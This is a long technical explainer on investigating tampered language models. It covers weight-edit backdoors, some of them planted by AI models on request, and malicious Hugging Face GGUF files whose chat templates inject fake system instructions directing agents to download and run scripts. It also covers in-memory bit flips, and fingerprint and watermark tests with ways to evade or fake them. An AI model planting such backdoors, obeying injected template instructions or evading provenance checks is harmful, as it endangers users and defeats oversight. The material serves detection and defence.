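In November 2026, several studies showed how little an attacker has to change. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, asked a cheap DeepSeek model to plant a backdoor in three small language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Each edited model was meant to label a positive review negative whenever a particular symbol followed it. The DeepSeek model had no training tools and no advice on which layer to edit, but it succeeded in all 18 runs. On average, the edited models misclassified 99.2% of positive reviews when the symbol was present.

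Wang and colleagues set a harder task, in which the editing model could not run the target model. Of the five AI models they tested, only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. When the target was the language model, GPT-5.6 Sol changed over eleven times as many weights as Astra without producing a working backdoor. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a change is.

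*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues) describes Lazarus, a Microsoft method that makes an AI agent issue an attacker's command when a trigger appears. Lazarus rewrites fewer than ten neurons that normally contribute almost nothing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the central idea by itself in February 2026. As of November, Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) used a more conventional search to make Microsoft's Phi-2 model produce a chosen word.

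| Study | Weights changed | Effect on ordinary tests | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | From 6,144 weights to most of one matrix | Average scores within 1.7 percentage points | $1.74 and 16.5 minutes per run |
| Wang and colleagues, language model | 0.02% to 0.11% | Accuracy from 0.3 points lower to 0.7 higher | Not reported |
| Zeng and colleagues | Six or seven neurons in two of the models | Up to 6.7 points lower on mathematics and 4.5 points lower on computer tasks | A few hundred training steps |
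| Tanveer, Phi-2 | About 0.0002% | Same most likely next word throughout eight test prompts | 332 seconds |

Benchmarks miss such edits mainly because they do not contain the trigger. Side effects are small enough to look like chance. On one set of 88 computer tasks in *Lazare, veni foras*, for example, the edited model completed 37 and the original 41, with one attempt at each. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same because an edit corrects almost as many mistakes as it causes. On one set of ordinary reviews, Liu, Xu and colleagues found that about 46 classifications changed on average, but accuracy moved by only 0.09 percentage points.

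Simple weight statistics similarly fail because they average over too many numbers. The smallest edit by Liu, Xu and colleagues changed one neuron and left about 99.9995% of the model's weights the same. Other edits changed almost every number in a large matrix but shifted its norm by as little as 0.29%. Both kinds should be easy to find with the right reference copy, since every other matrix is identical to the original.

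Zeng and colleagues advise looking for a few weight vectors that have changed a lot, because fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly. This should work for their own edits and the one-neuron edit. It could miss the other 17 edits by Liu, Xu and colleagues, which make a small, low-rank change across a whole matrix, so an investigator should also check the rank and location of any changes. An attacker could also briefly fine-tune the model after the edit so that every matrix differs from the reference.

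Without a reference copy, the evidence is weaker. Zeng and colleagues gave 114 edited and 103 clean models, one at a time, to two AI auditors. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited models and only one clean model, but gave no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% of the edited models and two clean ones, and declared 41% of the edited models clean. A flag from either auditor is strong grounds for a closer look, at least for edits of this kind. A "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 is much weaker evidence, because it was only about 2.3 times as likely to give that verdict to a clean model as to an edited one.

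Tanveer's scanner, which can also work without a reference, labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label can't show that a model is clean.

### Templates and appended data

Comparing tensors would not have exposed the five malicious Hugging Face models described at the start, because the harmful material was outside the weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site on 26 November 2026 and found only those five, which came from two accounts.

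A GGUF file begins with a header that gives the position of every tensor. The software that runs the model reads only the data at those positions, so Mir2k, the account behind two of the models, could put its trojan after the last tensor without affecting how they ran. In these models, the chat template instructed the model to start every answer with a command that would unpack the trojan if the user ran it. In the other account's three models, the template inserted a fake system instruction when the user's message contained a common phrase, directing any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

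KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and replaced the templates only on 26 November. Someone who inspected the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong, although the trojan was already in the file. An investigator therefore needs the exact file that the victim downloaded, or at least the download date and the repository's version history.

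KIberblick also checked part of the finding independently. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but a model on another site, Ollama, still had the same SHA-256 digest as one of the malicious files and showed 173 downloads. Hashes are very good at recognising a known file under a new name.

The 2,428 downloads are not a count of infected computers, although Malspark's headline uses the word "victims". The site hosted at least five malicious models. The scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, so it would not have found a backdoor in the weights.

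Investigators can check for appended data by calculating where the last tensor ends and comparing that with the file's length. Safetensors, another common format, does not allow spare bytes. Templates are readable text, so an investigator can compare them line by line with the publisher's version. Configuration and program files need the same comparison. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake model whose configuration pointed to malicious Python code. On a computer set to trust such code, the malicious code ran before the software had read any weights.

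### Changes that exist only in memory

A running model can be altered even when its file is intact. Software copies the weights into memory before using them, and an intruder who controls the server can overwrite that copy while the file on disk keeps its correct hash and valid signature. Some attacks flip individual bits in memory, and a single flip can be enough to do damage. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

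To detect a change to the weights in memory, an investigator has to recover them from the running machine, as the AiP tool does, and compare them with a reference copy. Software may convert or rearrange weights as it loads them, so a fair reference is a memory copy from a second machine with the same hardware and software that has just loaded the same file. If a restart fixes the fault and the files are unchanged, an in-memory change is one possible explanation.

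### What the firm's copies show

The publisher signed its release, and the signature on the firm's stored download is valid, so nobody altered the model on its way to the firm. The weights recovered from the server's memory match those from a second machine that has just loaded the deployed file. The investigator then repeats the compression with the same software and settings on the same machine and gets a file identical to the deployed one, which rules out an edit made during or after compression.

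Next, the investigator removes the firm's system prompt and uses the publisher's original template. The deployed model still writes unsafe code for 93 of 100 requests that name the customer, so neither the prompt nor the template explains the fault. The uncompressed fine-tuned version does so for 95 of 100, and the original download for 3 of 100.

The fault therefore appeared between the download and the end of fine-tuning. Over that period, 99.9% of the weights changed by small amounts, across every layer, and no row stands out. Ordinary fine-tuning produces this pattern with or without poisoned examples. The firm saved no checkpoints during the run, so the investigator cannot completely rule out a direct edit that later training covered up. The publisher's model may also have already contained a hidden weakness that fine-tuning brought out.

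## Which earlier model do these weights come from?

The small changes spread across every layer of the firm's model already suggest that it descends from the original download. Other investigators may not be able to compare the weights so directly. An intruder may have rearranged them so that they no longer line up with the reference copy, changed the model's size, or put it behind a service that returns only text. The model's documentation may not help either. The networking company Cisco warns that people can fake it on public model sites, and that a model described as trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another.

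Researchers have therefore looked for fingerprints, which are properties of a model that reveal which earlier model it came from. Ordinary training leaves these properties behind, so nobody has to plant them in advance.

### A test for shared starting weights

A new model's weights start as random numbers. Training adjusts these numbers without erasing every trace of them, and a fine-tuned model inherits the traces from its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that uses these traces to check whether two models are related. The null hypothesis, the assumption the investigator tries to reject, is that the two models started from independent random numbers. Two models with independent random starts count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one learned by imitating the other's outputs.

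The test relies on a symmetry inside the model. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units. Each unit multiplies the layer's input by its own row of weights, and the layer adds up the units' contributions. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, an engineer can swap two units, along with all their weights, without changing the model's behavior.

Every unit's starting weights are drawn at random in the same way, and the usual training methods treat all units alike. If the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. Training was therefore just as likely to produce a shuffled copy of the finished model as the model itself. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable. An investigator can use them to see what chance alone would produce, without a second training run.

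To run the test, the investigator chooses a test statistic, which can be any measure of how similar two models are, such as the distance between their weights. The investigator calculates it for the original pair, then shuffles the hidden units of the first model 99 times and compares each shuffled copy with the second model. If the models are unrelated, the original order has no special connection to the second model, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 versions. If one model descends from the other, unit 17 in the parent still corresponds to unit 17 in the child, so the original order matches much better than any shuffled one.

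The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is the number of shuffled copies that fit at least as well as the real model, plus one, all divided by 100.

| Shuffled copies that fit at least as well | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 of 99 | (1 + 0) ÷ 100 = 0.01 |
| 4 of 99 | (1 + 4) ÷ 100 = 0.05 |
| 62 of 99 | (1 + 62) ÷ 100 = 0.63 |

This p-value is exact regardless of what data the developers used. It also requires no assumptions about how the second model was made, so a developer can test a suspected copy without trusting the person who supplied it.

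However, 99 copies can never give a p-value below 0.01, and an investigator who checks a few hundred unrelated models will get several results that low by chance. Reaching one in a million this way would take 999,999 copies. Zhu and colleagues avoid the extra work by using a different statistic. In each layer, they measure how similar every unit in one model is to every unit in the other, and find the best one-to-one pairing. They then check how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

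r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. Suppose a layer has five units. If they pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the other model, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. If they pair with units 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4, Σd² is 22 and r is −0.1, about what a random pairing would give. With thousands of units, even a modest correlation would almost never arise by chance. The distribution of r for random pairings is known, so the investigator can calculate a p-value for each layer directly and then combine the results.

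Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same structure as the 7-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's family of open models. These make 210 pairs, of which 69 were related according to public documentation. The test identified all 69. The table gives some of the results for Llama 2.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | p-value from 99 copies | p-value from pairing units by weights |
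|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | No | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10^-307 |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10^-307 |

Llemma is the most impressive of these because its weights were trained on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments) after Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

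The test also worked on a leaked model, Miqu-70B. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said in 2024 that Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu-70B with the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and again got a p-value below 10^-307. Comparing it with Llama 3.1, a later model of the same size, gave a p-value of 0.57. The test confirmed the model's ancestry, but it could not have helped identify who leaked the file.

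### Rearranged weights and changed architectures

An intruder who knows about this test can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model works as before, but its unit 17 no longer corresponds to unit 17 in the earlier model.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second version to withstand this. In many current models, each hidden unit has two rows of incoming weights, called the gate and the up projection, and multiplies their results. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both rows, or the model's output changes. The investigator feeds the same text to both models and pairs their units twice, once by how the gates respond and once by how the up projections respond. If the models are related, the two pairings should agree even after a shuffle, because the shuffle moves both rows together. Otherwise, the pairings should be independent of each other.

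This version lacks the exact guarantee. It depends on a conjecture that nobody can rearrange the gates and up projections separately without changing what the model does, and on the two pairings being unrelated in independent models. In experiments, its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, and its results for every related pair were practically zero. But 141 pairs are only enough to check the false alarm rate at thresholds of around 0.01 or 0.05, so they can't confirm that a reported value of 10^-60 means one false alarm in 10^60.

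Another experiment shows why the threshold should be strict. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same recipe and data but different random starts, and compared them at four points in training. The second version of the test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027. The last would have been a false match at the common threshold of 0.05.

The researchers also tried to fool the second version of the test. They took a descendant of Llama 2 and replaced the hidden units in one layer with twice as many new ones, trained from scratch to imitate the old. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and the test still recognised the replaced layer every time. The test can also compare individual layers of models that differ in size. It identified the layers that Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to initialise the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. An investigator could use this to look for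 a part transplanted from another model.

A newer test, from *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025), usually needs only the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. It finds the rotation that best aligns one model's table with the other's. Related models need almost no rotation or a simple reordering, while unrelated models need a random rotation. The test made no mistakes on a benchmark of models known to be related or unrelated. Zhang and Goldstein also gave a small Qwen model a different tokenizer and a blank embedding table, then trained it further. The test found no relationship to the original after 1.6 billion tokens, but an overwhelming one after 3.3 billion. A negative result can therefore be wrong if someone recently replaced the table.

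The p-value at the end of that experiment was 10^-20806. This rules out coincidence if the test's assumptions hold, but the chance that somebody tested the wrong file is far higher than 10^-20806.

Other tools trade this statistical precision for convenience. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit combines five measurements of the weights into a score between 0 and 1, and can search for a model's relatives in a database of about 150 base models. In Cisco's own trial it misclassified 4 of 111 pairs, and all four involved drastic changes such as cutting a model from twelve layers to four. It appears to have made no false matches among 56 unrelated pairs, but that is too few to rule out a false-match rate of 5%. Investigators should also make sure the tool examines the weights, because it first compares the models' specifications to save time, and Cisco writes that identical specifications can be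 enough to decide the result. But the first Llama and Amber have the same structure as Llama 2 and are unrelated to it.

*AttnDiff* (2026) examines a model's internal activity. It uses pairs of prompts that differ by one word and records how the model's attention, meaning how strongly it connects each word with the others, changes from one prompt to the other. In the paper's plots, models from the same lineage cluster together. An investigator would also need error rates, because an unrelated model can fall near a cluster.

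### When the investigator can only see outputs

Customers and regulators often have no access to the weights. They can compare two models' answers instead, but similarity alone can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the first Llama, an unrelated model, than to those of Code Llama, which is descended from Llama 2.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, address this by testing whether the suspect's outputs match those of its supposed parent more often than those of unrelated models. They send the same random prompts to the suspect, the supposed parent and a set of control models, and record only the first token of each answer. The prompts avoid phrases that almost any model would complete in the same way.

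Suppose the suspect gives the same token as the supposed parent on 1,650 of 3,000 prompts, or 55%, and the most similar control agrees with the suspect on 45%. The gap is nearly eight standard errors, so luck in choosing the prompts cannot plausibly explain it. If that control instead agrees on 54%, the gap is less than one standard error and the test finds no relationship. To pass the test, the suspect must agree with the parent more often than with every control, each time by a statistically significant margin. Each comparison adds another chance of a false result, so the researchers tighten the thresholds. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005.

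They tested this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the largest with about 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the parents it named were correct. When the researchers gave it one suspected parent to check, as an investigator usually would, almost every match was correct. Using more prompts helped the test find more relatives, but also made it sensitive to slight similarities between unrelated models.

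The choice of controls matters most. With only four controls chosen at random, precision (the share of matches that were right) fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set. A medical model will resemble another medical model more than it resembles a general chatbot, so an investigator who uses only chatbots as controls may mistake a shared subject for shared ancestry. The p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for badly chosen controls. Nikolić and colleagues also did not test the method against someone trying to evade it.

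### The order of the training data

Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a model tends to remember what it saw late in training better than what it saw early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this link between memory and training order as a fingerprint. A palimpsest is a parchment that keeps traces of earlier writing after someone has written over it.

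The investigator takes a sample of the parent's training examples and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. If the suspect descends from the parent, examples from later in the parent's training should be slightly more probable on average. Otherwise, probability should be unrelated to training order, because the order was random and could not have affected an unrelated model. This holds even if the two models trained on identical data in different orders, so the test avoids the main weakness of comparing answers.

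The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Multiplying the correlation by the square root of the number of examples gives roughly how many standard errors it is from zero. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 examples is one standard error from zero, which could easily happen by chance. Over a million examples, it is ten standard errors from zero, and the p-value is about 10^-23. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce the number of queries about tenfold by subtracting the scores of an unrelated reference model, which corrects for some texts being easier for any model to predict.

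They tested 41 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models whose ordered training data is public. The p-value was at most 10^-8 for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse than their parents at predicting the original training text. A thief could escape detection this way, but only by damaging the stolen model.

The test also exposed what looks like an ordinary labelling mistake. Pythia-2.8b-deduped is a public model that researchers often use to study training. Its documentation says it was trained on data with duplicates removed. The test gave a p-value of 0.91 for the order of that data, but about 10^-60 for the order of the version with duplicates. The file was probably mislabelled, and checking its hash would not have revealed this.

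Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from text it had written, without querying it. One method counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data. With 640,000 tokens from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30, and it dropped below 0.05 only at 1.28 million, so their estimate that the method needs several hundred thousand tokens is optimistic. The other method repeats the last part of the parent's training several times with the data in a different order, and checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained ones do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but results varied widely.

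These tests differ greatly in who can use them.

| Test | What it requires | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | The weights of both models | Anyone, if both models are public; otherwise someone with copies of both |
| Agreement of outputs (Nikolić and colleagues) | Permission to send prompts to the suspect, the supposed parent and the controls | Customers, regulators and most outside researchers |
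| Training order, by querying the suspect (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The parent's training examples in order, and many queries to the suspect | The parent's developer, or anyone if the developer has published the ordered data |
| Training order, from text alone (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The ordered data and either a great deal of text or the means to retrain the parent | Usually only the parent's developer |

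### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused the Chinese company Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro MoE model on Qwen-2.5 14B, an open model from its rival Alibaba. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the evidence and claimed that Huawei had enlarged the Qwen model by upcycling, in which a developer uses a smaller model's weights to start a bigger one, and had then trained it further. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying it had not built Pangu by continuing to train another company's model.

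Each layer has four matrices that control attention. For each matrix, the group calculated the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how widely they are spread. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B had an average correlation of 0.927. Across twelve models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

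That gap deserves an explanation, and independent evidence suggests the statistic is useful. Zhang and Goldstein tested it on their benchmark, where it correctly matched 99.2% of related pairs at a setting that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated ones. At that setting, a match would be about 99 times as likely for a related pair as for an unrelated one. But they note that the benchmark lacks enlarged models, the kind of relationship alleged here. For enlarged models, Yoon and colleagues relied mainly on one known example, a Qwen model that Alibaba had enlarged itself and whose curves resembled its parent's.

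A deeper problem is that the statistic reduces millions of weights to one number per matrix, so each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring points are often similar. Two smooth curves can correlate strongly just because both rise towards the last layer, perhaps because the developers used similar training settings. The shuffling test cannot measure how often this happens, because shuffling the rows of a matrix does not change its standard deviation, so all 99 copies would tie with the original. The only way to estimate this is to compare other models, and twelve is a small sample, especially when several come from the same family. Within the Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

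Yoon and colleagues also say that their method withstands rescaling of the weights, but this is true only if someone multiplies every layer by the same number. Zhang and Goldstein list a change that can be made to a single layer, in which someone multiplies the query matrix by a number and divides the key matrix by the same number. The two changes cancel out, so the model behaves as before. If the matrices' standard deviations were 0.02 and 0.03, doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix would make them 0.04 and 0.015. By choosing a different number for each layer, someone could give the query curve almost any shape.

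Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of fabrication and misconduct, which no correlation between weights can establish. They also say in one place that Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens and in another that it was 15 trillion. The high correlation was a good reason to run a stronger test, and anyone could do so because both models are public. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models, but they describe it only as "of unclear origin" and do not discuss a verdict.

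### Removing and faking fingerprints

Some fingerprints are easy to remove or block. One kind consists of prompts that researchers optimise until one model gives a particular answer and other models don't. These prompts usually look like strings of random fragments. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) shows that someone hosting a stolen model can detect them by how improbable they are and refuse to answer, with very little effect on ordinary users.

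Removing traces from the weights is harder. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to a small Qwen model's embedding table. When the noise was as large as the weights themselves, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 50% to 27%, close to guessing, but they could still easily recognise the model with their test. A cleverer thief would rearrange the weights without harming the model, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of such changes could escape their current method. The thief could also train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the stolen one's answers. Tests on the weights would then correctly show that the two models are independent, despite the copied behaviour.

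Faking a relationship seems to have attracted less research, but the way the tests work suggests some methods. A dishonest accuser could download a competitor's model, fine-tune it slightly, and present the result as an older model that the competitor must have copied. Every test of the weights would find a relationship, because the two models are in fact related. An accuser could also fool the training-order test by measuring the probability that the competitor's model assigns to each training example, sorting the examples by that probability, and claiming to have used them in that order. The claimed order would then correlate almost perfectly with the probabilities. To prevent this, a developer can record a digest of its model and training order with an independent timestamp before any dispute begins.

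### What shared ancestry means in a tampering inquiry

An investigator who rejects the null hypothesis concludes that the two sets of weights share an origin. One model may descend from the other, or both may descend from a third. The two models could even have started from the same random numbers because two teams used the same software with the same seed, the number that determines its random choices. Zhang and Goldstein count such models as related and confirm experimentally that their test detects the connection.

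A match doesn't show which model was derived from the other, or when. Zhu and colleagues and Zhang and Goldstein both say that their methods cannot reconstruct a family tree. A match also doesn't show whether anyone acted maliciously, or who did. A poisoned model and a benign one fine-tuned from the same parent will both match that parent.

When a company tests whether someone has swapped its model, it expects a match with the approved version, so unlike in the usual case, the suspicious result is the lack of a match. If the weights test finds no relationship, the investigator should run the version of the test that tolerates rearranged units before concluding that someone has replaced the model.

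### Was the firm's model swapped?

The investigator has already shown that the deployed file is an exact compression of the fine-tuned version, so only that version needs to be tested against the original download. Pairing the hidden units gives a p-value below 10^-307, so the firm's model and the approved one share an origin. The signature and dates on the download indicate which came first.

This rules out a swap for an unrelated model. But many people fine-tune popular open models, so an intruder could have replaced the firm's model with somebody else's fine-tuned version of the same download, which would pass the test just as easily.

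The training-order test can separate these possibilities. The firm's training log recorded the random seed used to shuffle the 40,000 fine-tuning examples, so the investigator can recreate their order. The original download is a good reference model because it existed before the shuffle, so its scores can't depend on that order. The investigator subtracts the probability score it gives each example from the fine-tuned model's score, and finds that the difference has a correlation of 0.03 with how late the example came in training. That is about six standard errors from zero (0.03 × √40,000), with a p-value of about 10^-9. Somebody else's fine-tuned version would show no such correlation, so the weights almost certainly came from the firm's own run.

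The result is also evidence about the stored data. With ordinary shuffling software, the same seed produces a completely different order if the list is even one example longer or shorter, so the preserved set probably has the same number of examples as the one the model trained on. But someone could have rewritten a few hundred of those examples afterwards without noticeably weakening the correlation. The correlation could also have survived a direct edit to the weights after the run.

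## What can watermarks planted in advance prove?

The ancestry tests rely on traces that nobody meant to leave. A developer can also plant a mark, called a watermark, before releasing a model and look for it later. Researchers use the term for three kinds of mark. An ownership watermark has to survive changes to the model so that the developer can recognise a copy. A fragile watermark has to break when anyone changes the weights, so that the developer can detect tampering. A text watermark is embedded in a model's output and can show that somebody trained another model on that output.

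Papers use "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) calls its planted marks fingerprints and says in a footnote that others have "abused" the word watermark. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, uses the term "weight watermark as fingerprint". Readers told that a model has a fingerprint should therefore check whether someone planted it, because a planted mark's value as evidence depends on how well that person kept it secret and documented it.

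### Writing a mark into the weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues hid a 256-bit message in one layer of an image-recognition model. The owner keeps a secret table of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each of the layer's weights (averaged across its filters) by the number in the same position of the row and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. For example, weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 with a row of 1, 2 and −1 give 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.4, so the bit is 0.

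Uchida and colleagues embedded the message by adding a penalty for wrong bits to the ordinary training objective, so training produced weights that both performed the task and encoded the message. The model's error rate was 7.97% with the watermark and 8.04% without it. The watermark survived fine-tuning, and all 256 bits remained readable after the researchers removed 65% of the parameters.

An informed attacker can do more damage by overwriting this kind of mark with another, a weakness noted in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025). A newer method, described in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), stores 64 bytes in a 7-billion-weight Llama model by rearranging its weights in ways that leave its output unchanged. A thief who can rearrange hidden units to defeat an ancestry test can presumably scramble this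 message the same way. Reading any mark of this type also requires access to the weights, so it can't be done when the suspect model is available only through a service.

### Secret questions and answers

For models behind a service, the owner can train the model to give unlikely answers to secret questions. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, did this with 100 abstract images, each given a random label such as "automobile". Marked models gave the chosen label for all 100 images, while unmarked models did so for 7% of them when there were ten possible labels and 1% when there were a hundred.

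*Instructional Fingerprinting* applied the idea to language models. Its questions mix classical Chinese, Pokémon names in Japanese and random word fragments, and the answer is always the Japanese word for hedgehog. In the paper's own tests, a version that works through a service kept at least 75% of its question-answer pairs after fine-tuning.

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) retested that method in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* and got much worse results. Their own scheme replaces fixed answers with a common text watermark. At each step, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green" part of the vocabulary, and the model picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. They trained models to do this only when the conversation was in French. To test a model, the owner sends 1,000 French prompts, for about $0.20, and counts the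 green tokens in the replies.

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked model should produce about 25% green tokens. Suppose 20,000 tokens from a suspect model are 27% green. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20,000), or 0.3 percentage points, so the excess is about 6.5 standard errors. The owner can detect even a faint signal because they can always request more text.

In the table, a test counts as passed only if all five attempts found the mark. The three models had between 1 and 8 billion weights.

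| Scheme, as tested by Gloaguen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Pruning (setting 20% or 50% of weights to zero) | Compression to 8 or 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text watermark | 18 of 18 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| *Instructional Fingerprinting* | 1 of 18 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| 1,024 natural-sounding pairs | 1 of 18 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 6 |

The French mark also survived further training on French conversations, which should have been the best way to weaken it. Anyone who finds out that the mark is tied to French can avoid detection by refusing French prompts, though a commercial service would lose customers by doing so.

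The third row is hard to reconcile with the results of the scheme's inventors. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) found that 77% of 1,024 pairs, and more than 60% of 8,192, survived fine-tuning. They used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions. Survival seems to depend heavily on such details, so owners should measure it on their own model instead of relying on a published rate.

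Merging can also threaten a watermark, because it blends the weights of two related models and an unmarked partner can dilute the mark. *KinGuard* (2026) tests this by merging a marked Llama 2 7B with a mathematics model in four ways. Its mark, a body of knowledge taught to the model instead of isolated answers, stayed near 100%, while merging quickly erased two older secret-pair marks, including the one from *Instructional Fingerprinting*. The proportions also matter, so *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) varies the marked model's share from 10% to 90%. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks remained effective after compression and that most also survived fine-tuning almost intact.

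### How often would an unrelated model pass?

Suppose an unrelated model gives each secret answer with probability p, independently of the others. It then matches all n pairs with probability pⁿ. Fine-tuning erases some pairs, so owners usually have to accept fewer matches. The probability that the unrelated model matches at least m pairs is the sum of C(n,i) pⁱ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ over i from m to n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs from n.

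Nasery and colleagues provide two realistic values for p. They choose sensible but uncommon answers, which the model gave with an average probability of 1.4% before marking. They also draw each answer at random from three candidates, so if the draw stays secret, no unrelated model can be expected to match more than a third of the pairs, however similar it is to the marked one.

| Matches required out of 10 | Chance of passing if p = 1.4% | Chance of passing if p = 1/3 |
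|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 70% |
| 5 | 1 in 8 million | 21% |
| 10 | 3 in 10^19 | 1 in 59,049 |

A claim that "the mark matched" means little unless the reader knows how many pairs were tried, how many had to match, and how often comparable unmarked models match. Using more pairs strengthens the evidence most. If unrelated models match 1.4% of pairs by chance, one tested on 1,024 pairs would match about 14, while a fine-tuned copy that kept 77% of the marked responses would match nearly 800.

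A large supply of pairs also matters because each test uses some up. The operator of a hostile service can record and block any secret question the owner sends. Nasery and colleagues planted as many as 24,576 pairs in one model without significantly harming its performance.

The pairs can also be used to trace leaks. Each recipient gets a copy of the model with a different random selection of pairs, and the owner checks which selection best fits the leaked model. Recipients might pool their copies and suppress any answer on which the copies disagree, but this leaves the pairs that all their copies share. In experiments with 2,048 copies and about 500 pairs in each, the method almost always identified at least one of three colluding copies. That is valuable in a theft inquiry, but it doesn't establish who leaked the copy, since an intruder may have taken it from an honest recipient.

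### Marks that are meant to break

An ownership watermark is poor at revealing tampering because it is designed to survive changes to the model. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their watermarked radio-recognition model on other devices, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 94.3%, but watermark verification still succeeded every time.

A fragile watermark is a pattern that the developer spreads across the weights so that almost any change disturbs it. It adds little for an investigator who can compare the file's digest with a trusted one. Fragile marks are more useful to someone who can only send inputs to a hosted model, because they can test it with inputs on which the original model was almost undecided. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 50.01% and "no" 49.99%, a very slight change to the weights may reverse its answer. The developer records the model's answers at release, and anyone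 can later send the same inputs and compare the answers.

The smallest change this can catch depends on the test inputs and on how precisely the service reports its outputs. If an output moves 40 times as far as a weight, and the service rounds outputs to the nearest 0.001, a change of about 0.000025 in that weight would be enough to show. But a weight that doesn't affect the output for any test input can change by any amount without being detected. Test inputs that lack the trigger could therefore easily miss a backdoor such as Microsoft's Lazarus, which sits in nearly idle neurons.

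Very sensitive inputs also cause false alarms. When two answers score almost equally, rounding differences between chips can change which one the model gives, so the developer has to record the expected answers for each approved combination of hardware and software.

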